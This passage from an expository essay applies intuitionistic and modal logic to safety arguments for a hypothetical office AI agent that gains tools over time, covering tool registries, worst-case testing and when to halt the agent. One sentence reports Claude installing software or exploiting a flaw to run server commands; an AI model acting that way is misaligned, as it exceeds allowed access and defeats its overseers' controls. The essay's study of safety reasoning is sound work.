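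The limit model for the office agent is an imaginary agent that has every action the real one could ever gain. If growth converges in this sense, "the agent could gain a catastrophic action" is true today exactly when the imaginary agent has one. The firm can then ignore the order in which the real agent gains actions and reason classically about the imaginary one.

This method does not work for the agent that can have either the file reader or outside email, but not both. An imaginary agent with both abilities could leak client files, which the real agent can never do. The firm would have to examine a separate agent for each branch.

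Hamkins (2025) repeats the argument in *A Potentialist Conception of Ultrafinitism*. He thinks accepting convergent stages but rejecting their limit is like accepting the real numbers but rejecting the complex numbers, which we can represent as pairs of real numbers.

Linnebo and Shapiro find a difference between the two views in the logic of plurals, which concerns several objects taken together. An actualist accepts that there are some objects that together include everything, but a potentialist does not, because any objects available together belong to some stage, and later stages contain more. No inventory the firm draws up at any stage will therefore include every action the agent could gain, which matters to anyone who audits agents by inventory. But the safety claim generalises over single actions, not collections of them, so Hamkins seems to be right that the choice between the views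 matters little for that claim when growth converges.

He goes too far, at least for agents, when he describes convergent potentiality as waiting for the inevitable. Convergence guarantees that the firm can still connect the console later, but the firm may never do so.

Hamkins thinks that a truly potentialist view must allow *radical branching*, in which some developments permanently close off others. Such growth obeys S4 but not, in general, S4.2. Brauer (2022), in *The Modal Logic of Potential Infinity*, argues that we then need, in addition to □ and ◇, an operator for what will eventually happen in every possible expansion. In the forked model, the agent could gain a catastrophic action, but this is not inevitable, because the firm may choose the calendar. Brauer also proves that adding this operator to S4 makes the set of valid formulas far too complex for any program to list. He concludes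 that a natural translation of ordinary mathematics is unlikely when growth branches.

Branching does not by itself require intuitionistic logic either. Brauer (2023), in *A Classical Modal Theory of Lawless Sequences*, studies lawless sequences from Brouwer's mathematics, in which someone chooses numbers one at a time without ever adopting a rule. Different choices lead to incompatible futures. Brauer describes these sequences in a modal theory with classical logic and shows that this theory can interpret the standard intuitionistic theory of them. So an engineer can reason classically about a branching agent, but has to write the modal operators explicitly.

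### Writing scripts and connecting tools

An agent may gain some actions in a convergent way and others in a branching way. Writing one script rarely stops the office agent from writing another, but the firm's choice between two tools may be final. Linnebo's two-part modal logic can represent this difference, although it was designed for mathematics, not agents.

The first modality is about generating objects. □_G φ is true if φ holds however generation continues with the means available at the present stage, and ◇_G φ is true if those means could bring φ about. The second modality is about settling truths. □_D φ is true if what is available at the present stage already settles φ, whatever objects and means of generation appear later. In the office example, the agent's present tools are its means of generation, and connecting a new tool adds to them.

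Two principles connect the modalities:

- *Subsumption*, □_D φ → □_G φ: if φ is settled, nothing the agent generates with its present means can make φ false.
- *Mixed convergence*, ◇_G □_D φ → □_D ◇_G φ: if the agent could settle φ by generating something now, it will still be able to do so at any later stage.

The second principle fits an agent that can still write today's scripts after the firm connects the calendar, but not if the firm revokes the tools those scripts need. Linnebo also assumes that generation is convergent, but not that the settling of truths is. If someone is freely choosing the digits of a sequence, the second digit could still be 0 or 1, and choosing either one permanently rules out the other. The firm's choice between two tools is similar.

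The choice between classical and intuitionistic logic depends on the converse of Subsumption, which Linnebo calls *Reverse Subsumption*:

□_G φ → □_D φ

Suppose no script the agent can write with its file reader and email tool could erase the client records. Then □_G ∀x¬C(x) holds. If the firm might later connect the storage console, □_D ∀x¬C(x) does not hold, so Reverse Subsumption fails. According to Linnebo, the principle would be justified if it were settled that no further means of generation will ever arise. For an agent, this would mean that nobody can add tools or open any other route to new actions.

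Linnebo proves that both modalities can be "switched off" by building them into the meanings of the ordinary logical words. The resulting logic for ordinary statements is exactly intuitionistic first-order logic, unless Reverse Subsumption is assumed, which makes it classical.

We can think of the difference as a gap between two collections of statements. The first contains the statements that the agent's present means of generation could settle as true, and it never shrinks as the agent develops. The second contains those that could be settled as true at some later stage, by whatever means, and it never grows. If the firm may either connect the storage console or permanently exclude every dangerous tool, the safety claim is in the second collection but not the first. Reverse Subsumption closes the gap, and Linnebo treats the gap's size as a measure of how far the logic departs from classical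 logic.

Linnebo rejects Reverse Subsumption as a general principle because we can use any accepted ways of generating sets to specify further ways. He does accept a version restricted to the natural numbers. His reason for rejecting the general principle does not automatically apply to agents, because a firm could in principle block every way for an agent to gain new tools, while mathematicians cannot block every new way of generating sets. Whether Reverse Subsumption holds for an agent is therefore partly an engineering question.

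The full logic with both modalities is classical. An engineer who distinguishes "no script the agent can now write is catastrophic" from "it is settled that no action will ever be catastrophic" can therefore keep excluded middle for both statements. Intuitionistic logic becomes necessary when the engineer drops the modal operators and writes only ∀x¬C(x), relying on the meaning of "all" to distinguish the two statements.

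### Countermeasures that do not exist yet

Linnebo's analysis also leads to a revised form of Kripke semantics. Ordinary Kripke models are poorly suited to statements such as "every action has a countermeasure", for example that any change the agent makes to a file can be undone by another action. If M(y,x) means "y is a countermeasure to x", then ∀x∃yM(y,x) holds at a stage of an ordinary model only if, at that stage and every later one, each action already has a countermeasure in the domain. If each countermeasure needs a new countermeasure of its own, every stage must contain infinitely many actions.

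The revised clauses use generation for "some" and the settling of truths for "all":

- ∃yA(y) holds at a stage if the means available there could generate an object of which A holds.
- ∀xA(x) holds at a stage if, at that stage and every later one, including those where new means have appeared, A holds of every object in the domain.

"Every action has a countermeasure" now means that whenever the agent has an action, it can produce a countermeasure using what it has at that stage. The countermeasure does not have to exist yet, and each stage can be finite.

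Linnebo proves that these models validate exactly the theorems of intuitionistic first-order logic, as Kripke's do. To show that they validate only those theorems, we can turn any ordinary Kripke model into a revised one by stipulating that no stage can generate anything beyond what it already has. The revised clause for "some" then gives the same result as the old one, so any sentence that fails in an ordinary model also fails in a revised one.

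Under the new clause, whether "some action causes catastrophe" is true in June also depends on how the agent would get action b, which erases the records and backups.

| How the agent could get b | Ordinary Kripke model | Linnebo's revised model | Liberal potentialist translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could write b as a script with its June tools | false in June | true in June | true in June |
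| The firm would have to connect the storage console | false in June | false in June | true in June |

The revised model seems the most useful of the three for the firm. In the first case, the agent could take the catastrophic action without any further decision by the firm, so the danger exists in June even though nobody has written the script. In the second case, the firm can still prevent the action by leaving the console unconnected.

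The same reading is riskier for countermeasures. A firm that could write a recovery script may not write it before the agent deletes the files. If the safety argument requires the countermeasure to be in place when the dangerous action becomes available, the firm should say so, because "there is a countermeasure" no longer guarantees that under this reading.

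## Using classical logic for listed actions and intuitionistic logic for the rest

An engineer who writes safety arguments without modal operators can still use excluded middle for the tools the office agent has today. Those tools are on a list, and the reasons for doubting excluded middle concern tools that are not on it yet. The American logician Solomon Feferman proposed a similar division for mathematics, with the slogan that "what's definite is the domain of classical logic" and everything else belongs to intuitionistic logic.

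Feferman was thinking about the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, Feferman (1997) called the problem inherently vague and admitted relying on a "gut feeling", though one based on history and philosophy. He thought that mathematicians have a clear conception of the natural numbers but not of an arbitrary set of real numbers.

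By 2011 he had a logical framework for the idea. Rathjen (2019), in *The scope of Feferman’s semi-intuitionistic set theories and his second conjecture*, extracts two criteria from it:

- A concept P is definite over a domain if P(x) ∨ ¬P(x) holds for everything in the domain. In other words, P is a decided predicate.
- A domain is definite if quantifying over it always turns definite concepts into definite concepts.

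The second criterion is close to Dummett's idea of a definite totality, but Rathjen found no reference to Dummett in Feferman's papers on the subject.

### Semi-intuitionistic set theory

Feferman treated each set as definite and the universe of all sets as indefinite. His system therefore distinguishes *bounded* quantifiers, such as "for every x in the set a", from unbounded ones, such as "for every set x". The general logic is intuitionistic, but excluded middle holds for any formula whose quantifiers are all bounded. The system also has a principle of *bounded omniscience*: if φ(x) ∨ ¬φ(x) holds for every x in a set a, then either every member of a satisfies φ or some member does not. This applies even if φ itself contains unbounded quantifiers. (Feferman added a further classical rule about searches, Markov's principle, which the office example below does not use.)

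The boundary between classical and intuitionistic logic depends on which infinite collections a version of the system treats as sets. For each version, Rathjen gives a statement A for which that version does not prove "A or not A". Two of these statements involve *constructible* sets, which Gödel built in stages by defining new sets from earlier ones.

| Infinite collections accepted as definite | A statement left undecided |
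|---|---|
| the natural numbers | some real number is not constructible |
| the real numbers as well | the continuum hypothesis |
| all the subsets of any set | every set is constructible (if standard set theory is consistent) |

Moving the boundary changes which statements are undecided. In the third version, the sets of real numbers themselves form a set, so all the quantifiers in the continuum hypothesis are bounded and excluded middle holds for it.

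### Why the continuum hypothesis stays undecided

Feferman conjectured the entry in the second row, and Rathjen (2016) proved it in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories*. Logicians already knew that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. But those axioms are used with classical logic, so they trivially prove "the hypothesis is true or it is false". Feferman's system does not prove even that, although it proves every theorem of classical second-order arithmetic, which covers the natural numbers and sets of natural numbers.

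Rathjen argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose the system did prove "the hypothesis or its negation". The proof would then yield a program, in a generalised sense that allows infinite sets as inputs. In any universe of a certain kind, the program would take the set of real numbers and answer "yes" with evidence for the hypothesis, or "no" with evidence against it.
2. Rathjen builds a universe in which the hypothesis is false, so the program has to answer "no".
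3. The program's computation uses only the part of this universe below some level ρ.
4. He then builds a second universe that agrees with the first below ρ and has the same real numbers. Above ρ, it contains extra functions that make the hypothesis true.
5. The program runs exactly as before and answers "no", although the correct answer is now "yes".

A reviewer of the office agent could make the same mistake by relying on a test of only the tools the agent had in June. The test result would be the same whether the firm later connects the storage console, which makes the safety claim false, or the calendar, which leaves it true.

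Rathjen's theorem concerns what one formal system can prove. It does not show that the continuum hypothesis lacks a truth value, and he leaves that question to readers.

### A test for definite collections

Weyl called a property *extensionally definite* when its instances are marked out well enough for classical quantification. Linnebo turns this into a test that needs no modal operators. A collection X is extensionally definite if, for every decided predicate F,

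(some member of X is F) ∨ (no member of X is F)

Fischer and Zicchetti (2024), in *Definite totalities and determinate truth in conceptual structuralism*, show what follows from this for the natural numbers. Intuitionistic arithmetic already proves excluded middle for simple equations, and combining decided statements with "and", "or", "if" and "not" gives decided statements. If the numbers pass the test, adding "some" or "all" also keeps a statement decided. Excluded middle then holds for every statement of arithmetic, which gives classical arithmetic.

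They also show that a similar test for "all", which requires only that either every member is F or not every member is, would be too weak to give classical arithmetic. For example, in the model where the firm connects the storage console in July, "every action is harmless or not every action is" holds in June, but "some action is catastrophic or none is" does not.

Any finite registry of tools passes Linnebo's test. An empty registry passes because none of its members is F. Suppose a registry passes and we add a tool t. If an earlier member is F, the longer registry has a member that is F. If no earlier member is F, whether the longer registry has one depends on t, and F(t) ∨ ¬F(t) holds because F is decided. So the longer registry passes too, and we can repeat this step for every tool the firm has listed. Later purchases do not affect the result, because the June list still contains the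 same tools in July.

A claim about "every tool the agent will ever have" can fail. For example, it fails for the decided predicate C at the root of the forked model, where the firm may still connect either the storage console or the calendar.

Numbering the versions of the registry does not avoid this, even though each version will be finite and the version numbers are natural numbers. Linnebo lists a relevant principle, *Generalised Union*: if X is extensionally definite, and each member of X has an extensionally definite collection attached to it, then all those collections together are extensionally definite. But each attached collection has to pass the test for extensional definiteness now. At the root of the fork, "tool in version 2" does not pass, because version 2 may contain the console or the calendar.

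### When only one rule produces the objects

Infinite collections can pass as well. Weyl thought that nobody could go through all the natural numbers "one by one, like a police officer in his files", but he still regarded them as extensionally definite. Linnebo explains this with a version of Reverse Subsumption restricted to one kind of object, K:

□_G ∀x(K(x) → □_D φ(x)) → □_D ∀x(K(x) → φ(x))

Here □_G means "however generation continues with the present means", and □_D means "it is settled that". If φ is settled for every K that the present means could generate, the formula lets us conclude that φ is settled for all Ks, including any that appear later. This inference is justified if it is settled that only the present means will ever produce a K. Natural numbers meet this condition, because adding one is the only way to get a new number. On Weyl's view, sets of natural numbers do not meet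 it, because there are always further ways to specify them.

Strings over a fixed alphabet behave like the natural numbers. The only way to get a new string is to add a symbol to an old one, so classical quantification over strings is justified. Consider the claim that some string, fed to a copy of today's payments software, eventually makes it send money without approval. If the software is deterministic, either there is such a string or there is none. "Eventually" quantifies over the steps of a computation, which we can number, so classical logic applies there too. This does not tell us how to find such a string. A "decided" predicate obeys excluded middle, but a program may not be able to check it. Someone who follows Brouwer and rejects excluded middle for infinite collections can accept it here only if the claim limits both the length of the strings and the number of steps, say to 1,000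 symbols and a million steps.

A frozen registry also meets the condition. Freezing the registry here means ensuring that the agent will never have an unlisted tool. The agent may still have endlessly many actions, since a tool that runs scripts accepts any script. But each tool's possible inputs are strings, so by Generalised Union the calls to all the listed tools form an extensionally definite collection. If each action's description includes the surroundings, and these remain fixed, the firm can reason classically about all these calls.

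Locking a configuration file does not achieve this if the agent can install software or exploit a flaw to run commands on a server, as Claude did in the incidents Anthropic reported. So whether the restricted principle holds for an agent's tools depends on its security.

### Splitting the safety claim

Most firms will want to keep adding tools. Suppose that on 1 June the office agent has a file reader, an email tool and a calendar, all running under an old account that can delete backups. Every tool the firm adds later will run under a restricted account that cannot delete them. The argument from backups therefore covers the later tools but not the first three, which engineers have to inspect individually.

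Let R(x) mean that x is a call to one of the three registered tools in the surroundings of 1 June. The safety claim ∀x¬C(x) then has two parts:

1. ∀x(R(x) → ¬C(x)): no registered action causes catastrophe.
2. ∀x(¬R(x) → ¬C(x)): no other action causes catastrophe.

The two parts together imply the whole claim, even in intuitionistic logic. Suppose some action x were catastrophic. By the first part, x would not be registered. By the second part, x would then not be catastrophic, which is a contradiction.

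For the first part, the firm can use classical logic, assuming that each registered action either is catastrophic or is not. Suppose all the records and backups vanish from a test system that only these three tools could reach, and the logs are lost. If none of the registered actions were catastrophic, the records would still exist. The engineers can therefore conclude that at least one is catastrophic, even if they don't yet know which.

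For the second part, the firm may not assume that either some later action is catastrophic or none is. It needs an argument that covers any later action, such as the one from the restricted account.

The table shows which conclusions can pass between the two parts. "Additions" are the actions that are not registered.

| What the firm has established | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
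| No registered action is catastrophic | The safety claim holds if it also holds for additions | The safety claim holds |
| Some registered action is catastrophic | The safety claim is false | Some addition is catastrophic |
| The safety claim is false, and no registered action is catastrophic | Not every addition is harmless | Some addition is catastrophic |
| The safety claim is false, and no addition is catastrophic | Some registered action is catastrophic | A particular registered action is catastrophic |

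In each of the last two rows, one part of the safety claim is true and the whole is false, so the other part must be false. In the last row, the false part concerns the registry, which is extensionally definite, so the firm can infer that a catastrophic action exists. In the third row, the false part concerns the additions, and the firm cannot make that inference. A proof that the additions are safe is therefore useful even when the whole safety claim is false, because the firm then knows to look for the danger among the registered actions.

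The firm can extend classical reasoning to new tools by drawing up a new registry. When it connects a payments tool in July, the new registry lists four tools and passes the test for the same reason as the old one. The firm can then reason classically about the payments tool too, but not about tools it connects later.

### Whether the boundary is sharp enough

This method assumes a clear line between the definite and the indefinite. Fischer and Zicchetti point out that Feferman's notion of clarity is imprecise and comes in degrees. Feferman also held that mathematical structures exist only as conceptions that mathematicians share, and on such a view there may be no fact about whether a given conception is definite. *The concept of a set* (Weaver 2006) recommends classical logic only for surveyable collections, which someone could in principle search to the end. But Weaver concedes that people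 can disagree about which collections are surveyable. A finitist counts only finite collections as surveyable, while a classical set theorist counts every set.

Another objection is that the continuum hypothesis is not vague in the way Feferman suggested. *Feferman on inherent vagueness of CH* argues that if the hypothesis were too vague to have a truth value, anyone who later settled it would have changed its meaning. An intuitionist can avoid this problem by saying that the sentence has always had a definite meaning, without claiming that it has a definite truth value. This seems to describe the firm's additions better. "No addition causes catastrophe" means the same in June as in July, even if nothing in June settles whether it is true.

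The registry itself can have a vague boundary, though. If the vendor updates the calendar tool, people may disagree about whether it is still the tool on the list. An extensionally definite collection cannot have doubtful members, provided it is always settled whether two things are the same. Let F(x) be "x is the updated calendar". If the registry is extensionally definite, either some member satisfies F or none does, so the updated calendar is either in the registry or not. If that is unsettled, the registry is not extensionally definite.

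The firm can solve most of this problem by listing exact versions of its tools, identified by checksums, and counting every update as an addition. It should leave any action it is unsure about off the list. Treating a definite action as an addition may prevent the firm from drawing some conclusions, but it cannot lead to an invalid one, because every intuitionistically valid inference is also classically valid. Treating an addition as a listed action could lead to an invalid conclusion.

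Checksums do not help when the important part of a tool runs on someone else's server. The calendar program on the firm's computer may stay the same while the vendor changes what the online service does with its requests. By the definition of R, calls made after such a change are additions, but the firm may not know about the change.

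## Denying that every action is safe without naming a dangerous one

An engineer who discovers that a vendor has changed a tool may stop accepting the claim that no action causes catastrophe. There are four things the engineer might say instead:

1. ∃xC(x): some action causes catastrophe.
2. ¬¬∃xC(x): it is absurd that no action causes catastrophe.
3. ¬∀x¬C(x): it is absurd that every action is free of catastrophe.
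4. Nobody has proved the safety claim.

Let C(x) mean that action x is dangerous. The claim that every action is safe can be written as ¬∃xC(x) or ∀x¬C(x), which are equivalent in both classical and intuitionistic logic. Their negations, ¬¬∃xC(x) and ¬∀x¬C(x), are therefore equivalent in both logics too. ∃xC(x) implies both negations, but the reverse inference is valid only in classical logic, so quantifier duality fails in intuitionistic logic.

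In intuitionistic logic, "not every action is safe" does not imply "some action is unsafe", even given a perfect test for individual actions. In *The Drinker Paradox and its Dual*, Warren, Diener and McKubre-Jordens (2018) list the general form of this inference, ¬∀xP(x) → ∃x¬P(x), as a principle in its own right.

"Nobody has proved the safety claim" describes the firm's evidence and does not deny the claim. It becomes false when someone finds a proof, even if the agent stays the same. Hilbert and Bernays drew a related distinction, which Contu explains. In a mild sense, "there is no such number" means that we do not have one available. In their sharpened sense, which the symbol ¬ always expresses, it means that no number can have the property. "We have found no catastrophic action" is a mild denial of ∃xC(x), and "we have no safety proof" is a mild denial of the safety claim.

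The table compares the four statements in three situations.

| Statement | The firm can always still connect the storage console | The firm will make a final choice between the console and the calendar | The agent can never cause catastrophe, but nobody has proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∃xC(x) | fails | fails | fails |
| ¬¬∃xC(x) | holds | fails | fails |
| ¬∀x¬C(x) | holds | fails | fails |
| Nobody has proved the safety claim | true | true | true |

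The first situation is June in the two-stage model. The agent has only the harmless action a, but ¬∀x¬C(x) already holds because the console will make the catastrophic action b available in July.

Even if the engineers can describe b in advance, the negation of the safety claim can hold before it is settled which catastrophic action the agent could take. Suppose the firm will make a final choice between two tools, a storage console and an archive manager, and each would make a different catastrophic action available to the agent. The safety claim fails at the start and on both branches, so its negation holds at the start, before the firm has chosen a tool.

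*Generality explained* (Linnebo 2021) gives a reason for this failure that does not depend on equating truth with proof. If every student of a certain teacher was born on a Monday, that is probably a coincidence, and we can explain it only by going through the students. When the future is open, there is no complete list of instances to go through, so a universal claim needs an explanation that is at least partly general. Such a claim can therefore fail even when no counterexample exists now, because nothing rules out a later one.

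### When a search must succeed

*Markov's principle* restores part of the classical inference. Linnebo and Shapiro state it for any decidable formula F:

¬¬∃xF(x) → ∃xF(x)

The principle is named after the Soviet mathematician A. A. Markov. Melikhov (2015) notes in *Mathematical Semantics of Intuitionistic Logic* that the principles of Markov's Leningrad school are better known in the West as Russian constructivism.

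For example, suppose a program can check whether any given natural number has F, and it is absurd that no number has it. We can check 0, 1, 2 and so on until we find a number with F. If the search never ended, no number would have F, which is absurd, so the search must end.

Intuitionistic logic does not prove the principle, because the only reason to expect the search to end is that assuming it never ends leads to a contradiction. That contradiction does not provide a number or a limit on how far to look. Someone who accepts the principle treats an unlimited search as a legitimate way to find an example.

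Engineers could apply Markov's principle to the test system whose records and backups vanished. Only three registered tools could reach the system, so assuming that none of their actions is catastrophic leads to a contradiction. The engineers can restore the system and try every possible input string, shortest first, starting from a fresh copy each time. If the same string always has the same effect, then by Markov's principle they will eventually reach one that erases everything again.

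The tester can rely on this reasoning under three conditions:

- **A program can list the actions.** Every action must get its turn. The inputs to a frozen set of tools meet this condition, because they are strings.
- **The test always gives an answer.** This is difficult if the harm may appear only after an unknown delay, because the tester never knows when to give up on a string. The solution is to test pairs of strings and running times. In round n, the tester runs the first n strings for n steps each, so every string eventually gets as many steps as it needs.
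- **There is no deadline.** With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are about 10²⁰ strings of up to ten symbols. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take more than three million years.

The first condition fails when the set of actions can grow. In June, ¬¬∃xC(x) holds and C is decided for every action the agent has, but a search through those actions finds only a. The engineers could continue the search by testing each new tool when it arrives. But if the firm never connects the console, the search never succeeds, even though ¬¬∃xC(x) holds throughout.

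Numbering the tools in order of purchase does not help either, because no program can work out what the firm will buy next. Van Atten distinguishes investigative procedures, which reveal truths that already hold, from generative procedures, which bring about what makes a statement true. He uses this distinction against Dummett's argument that if we have a method for checking whether a number is prime, there must already be a fact about what the method would show. Van Atten finds this plausible for investigative procedures but not for generative ones. Trying strings on a frozen system is investigative, but buying the next tool is generative, so we have no similar reason to think that a long enough search was always going to find something.

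### The limited principle of omniscience

Markov's principle applies only when the tester already knows that it is absurd for every test to come out negative. Most testers instead have a long record of harmless results and want to know whether a catastrophic action exists.

The *limited principle of omniscience* (LPO) would give them an answer. Kirst and Zeng (2026), in *Blurred Drinker Paradoxes and Blurred Choice Axioms*, state it for functions f that assign "true" or "false" to each natural number:

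(∃n f(n) = true) ∨ (∀n f(n) = false)

LPO implies Markov's principle for natural numbers. If it is absurd that f is always false, LPO leaves only the other case, that f(n) is true for some n. But LPO is much stronger. If f(n) is true when a certain program has stopped by step n, Markov's principle means that the program stops if it cannot run forever, and we can find the step by running it. LPO means that the program either stops or runs forever. A general method for telling which would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

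LPO is close to Linnebo's criterion for an extensionally definite collection, which requires that for every decided predicate, some member satisfies it or none does. An engineer who accepts classical logic for strings can therefore accept LPO as true of the frozen tools, but LPO does not provide a test that ends, and a million harmless results leave both possibilities open. For the growing list of actions, even the truth of the corresponding claim is in doubt, since in June neither ∃xC(x) nor ∀x¬C(x) holds.

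### Testing only the most dangerous action

Testers with limited time often look for the worst case. If the agent's most dangerous action turns out to be harmless, they reason, the others must be harmless too. Classical logic seems to guarantee that there is always a suitable action to test:

∃x(¬C(x) → ∀y¬C(y))

In words, there is an action such that, if it is safe, all actions are safe. This is an instance of the *drinker paradox*, which the logician Raymond Smullyan popularised in a book of puzzles. In the paradox, every bar with at least one person in it contains someone such that, if that person drinks, everyone drinks.

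The classical proof that some action satisfies "if it is safe, all are" has two cases. If every action is safe, every action satisfies this conditional. If some action is not safe, that action satisfies it because the "if" part is false.

A tester can't use this proof, because choosing the action requires knowing whether the agent is safe. If testers could always identify the right action, they could settle the safety claim by testing that action alone, because a catastrophic result would refute the claim and a harmless one would prove it. Kirst and Zeng use this reasoning to prove that the drinker paradox for the natural numbers implies LPO.

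The paradox also fails in the June and July model, which has the same form as a countermodel that Warren and colleagues give:

1. In June, the agent's only action is a, so a is the only candidate for the worst case.
2. ¬C(a) holds in June.
3. ∀y¬C(y) fails in June because of b.
4. So ¬C(a) → ∀y¬C(y) fails, and in June there is no other action to try.

The statement becomes true in July, because the testers can then choose b. A June test of the worst action available at the time can therefore be correct and still give no information about July.

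Testing more actions does not solve the problem. Kirst and Zeng study a weaker "blurred" form of the paradox, which replaces the single drinker with a countable group: if everyone in the group drinks, everyone in the bar drinks. In testing, the group would be a set of tests. But any set of tests from June contains only a, so this form also fails in the June model.

The paradox can also fail when the list of actions is fixed. Suppose the actions are strings numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and by day n reviewers have certified strings 0 to n. Every string eventually gets a certificate, but there is no day by which all of them have one. So no string's certificate would guarantee that every string has one. Warren and colleagues use a model of this form and find that, with at least two objects, the paradox holds for every predicate only if the domain never changes and the stages lie on a single line.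 If there are infinitely many objects, every set of stages must also have a last member.

These additional failures depend on predicates, such as "certified", that are not decided from the start. If C is decided and the domain is fixed, either some action is catastrophic or all are safe, and the classical proof works. Worst-case testing for a decided C is therefore unreliable only because the domain can grow.

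Hilbert added a symbol for the worst case to his logic. According to Contu, the first version, τ, picked out the object least likely to have a property, so if it had the property, everything did. Hilbert soon replaced it with ε, which picks out the object most likely to have a property. In this notation, εxC(x) is an action that causes catastrophe if any action does.

Zach (2026) explains in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* how Hilbert hoped to avoid having to find such an object. Any one proof uses the axioms for ε only finitely many times, so a number that works for those uses is enough. In the simplest case, we start by guessing 0. If this makes one of the axioms false, that axiom gives us a number with the property, and we replace 0 with the smallest such number. The firm could similarly use the worst action found so far as a stand-in for the worst case. But Hilbert's method finds a number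 for one finished proof, while the firm needs an action that remains the worst case when new tools arrive.

Worst-case testing is sound when there is an independent reason why the tested action's safety implies the safety of all the others. Suppose that everything the agent does, now and later, runs under one account with fixed permissions. Let d be "delete or overwrite every file this account can reach". If the backups survive d on a copy of the system, no other action under that account can destroy them, because no such action can reach more files. The test therefore covers even tools that nobody has built yet. This conclusion depends on the account's fixed permissions, not on the drinker paradox.

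### Whether an open-ended claim has a negation

Weyl and Hilbert doubted that anyone could properly deny a universal claim about an infinite domain. If they were right, ¬∀x¬C(x) would have no clear meaning for an agent that keeps gaining actions.

Weyl's doubts came from his account of "all" and "some". In *Weyl's Quantifiers*, Toader (2024) quotes his comparison of an existential statement to a piece of paper that records the existence of a treasure but not its location. For Weyl, such a statement is worthless until someone produces an example. He regarded a universal statement as an instruction, and held that neither kind of statement describes a state of affairs. He therefore wrote in 1921 that it is "completely meaningless to negate" statements of either kind, so we cannot even formulate excluded middle for them.

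Critics have objected that nonsense is not a counterexample to a logical law. Toader replies that Weyl did not regard the quantified statements themselves as nonsense. On Toader's reading, asserting an existential statement obliges the speaker to look for an example, and asserting a universal one obliges the speaker to look for the general fact behind it. Logical negation does not apply to these obligations because it applies only to descriptions of how things are.

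Hilbert reached a similar conclusion in his 1925 lecture *On the infinite* about the finite reasoning on which he wanted to base mathematics. He called the statement that a + 1 = 1 + a for every numeral a "incapable of negation" from this standpoint. Like Weyl, he read it as a hypothetical statement about any numeral that someone might present. In finite reasoning, we therefore cannot argue that such an equation either holds for every numeral or has a counterexample. But Hilbert did not want to give up the simple laws of classical logic, so he added "ideal" statements, which have no finite meaning of their own, and hoped to prove that using them would never lead to a contradiction.

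Weyl's ban is stricter than intuitionistic logic, because it also excludes the inference from ¬∃xF(x) to ∀x¬F(x), which intuitionists accept (Engler 2023, *Wittgenstein on Weyl*). One of Weyl's arguments for the ban is weak. He reasoned that negating a universal statement would give an existential one, which he considered uninformative. Contu observes that this seems to rely on the constructively invalid inference from "not all" to "some not", and suggests that Weyl was thinking only of classical negation.

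Intuitionists reply by giving negation a different meaning. Contu credits Heyting's system with lifting Weyl's ban by treating ¬A as a proof that A leads to absurdity. On this reading, ¬∀x¬C(x) has a definite meaning, because we can prove it by deriving a contradiction from the safety claim. Zach makes the same point about consistency, noting that a constructive proof that no derivation of a contradiction exists assumes one and shows that this is impossible. Hilbert had already allowed in 1922 that denying a universal statement can make sense when we have a counterexample or can derive a contradiction from the statement.

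The intuitionist reply suits the firm better than Weyl's ban. If the firm must end up with either the storage console or the archive manager, and each makes a catastrophic action available, engineers can derive a contradiction from the safety claim without knowing which tool it will be. Weyl's rule would prevent them from stating this result. His treasure comparison is still a fair warning about reports that an agent "has a dangerous capability" but do not identify it, because they give the firm a reason to search but no specific action to block.

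### What the firm can do with a refutation

Suppose the engineers have refuted the safety claim but cannot name a catastrophic action. They know that no correct safety argument is possible while the agent can develop in the ways the refutation assumes, and this can justify halting it. If they only lacked a safety proof, they could justify halting the agent only as a precaution, since it might be safe.

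But the engineers cannot tell from the refutation which command to block, which permission to remove or what to monitor. Blocking the storage console's erase command in advance does not help if the firm buys the archive manager.

Their next step depends on which actions the refutation relies on. If it relies only on tools that the firm might add, the firm can decline to add them and keep the agent running. Permanently freezing the tools changes the domain, so the old refutation no longer applies. In the June model, the agent would be left with only action *a*, and the safety claim would be true.

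Freezing the agent's tools does not remove the danger if the refutation relies on tools the agent already has, as it does when the test system loses its records. But it gives the engineers a fixed list of inputs to search, and by Markov's principle they can then expect the search to succeed. The principle gives no limit on how long this will take, so they should keep the agent switched off while they look.

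## Which proofs by contradiction survive

Engineers can also use a contradiction to show that an agent is safe. Mathematics and Computation's *Proof of negation and proof by contradiction* (2010) distinguishes two kinds of argument that people often call proof by contradiction. A *proof of negation* assumes A, derives an absurdity and concludes ¬A. A *proof by contradiction* proper assumes ¬A, derives an absurdity and concludes A. Intuitionistic logic always allows the first, because ¬A means that A leads to absurdity. The second establishes only ¬¬A, and getting from there to A requires double negation elimination, which intuitionistic logic does not allow in general.

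The usual proof that √2 is irrational is a proof of negation. Suppose √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even, say a = 2c. But then b² = 2c², so b is even too, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms. Since "irrational" just means "not rational", this completes the proof, and there is no double negation to remove.

### Assuming that a catastrophic action exists

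The argument from backups for the office agent has the same form:

1. Suppose some action x causes catastrophe, which here means the permanent loss of all client records.
2. Everything the agent does runs under an account that cannot alter or delete the backups, so x does too.
3. The backups therefore survive x, which contradicts step 1.

So ¬∃xC(x), which is equivalent to the safety claim ∀x¬C(x).

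We can rearrange any intuitionistic proof of "not A" so that it assumes A and derives a contradiction. A reviewer therefore has no reason to distrust a safety argument just because it begins by supposing a catastrophe.

### Assuming that the safety claim is false

Now suppose the engineers assume that the safety claim is false and derive an absurdity. This gives them ¬¬∀x¬C(x). They seem to need double negation elimination to finish, but they can get the safety claim without it:

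1. Take any action a, and suppose C(a).
2. Then ∀x¬C(x) is false.
3. This contradicts ¬¬∀x¬C(x), so ¬C(a).
4. Since a could be any action, ∀x¬C(x).

Potter proves a general result of this kind for arithmetic, where double negation elimination holds for every formula built from equations without "or" or "some". Potter's proof relies on equations being decidable, but the proof above doesn't need C to be decidable, because ¬C(a) is already a negation.

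The same steps do not work for ∀xS(x), "every action is certified". From ¬¬∀xS(x) we get ¬¬S(a) for each action a, but not S(a). Suppose the agent's only action in June is a, and a reviewer is certain to certify it in July. Then ¬¬∀xS(x) holds in June, but ∀xS(x) does not. A firm that drew the classical conclusion in June would treat an unreviewed action as certified until July.

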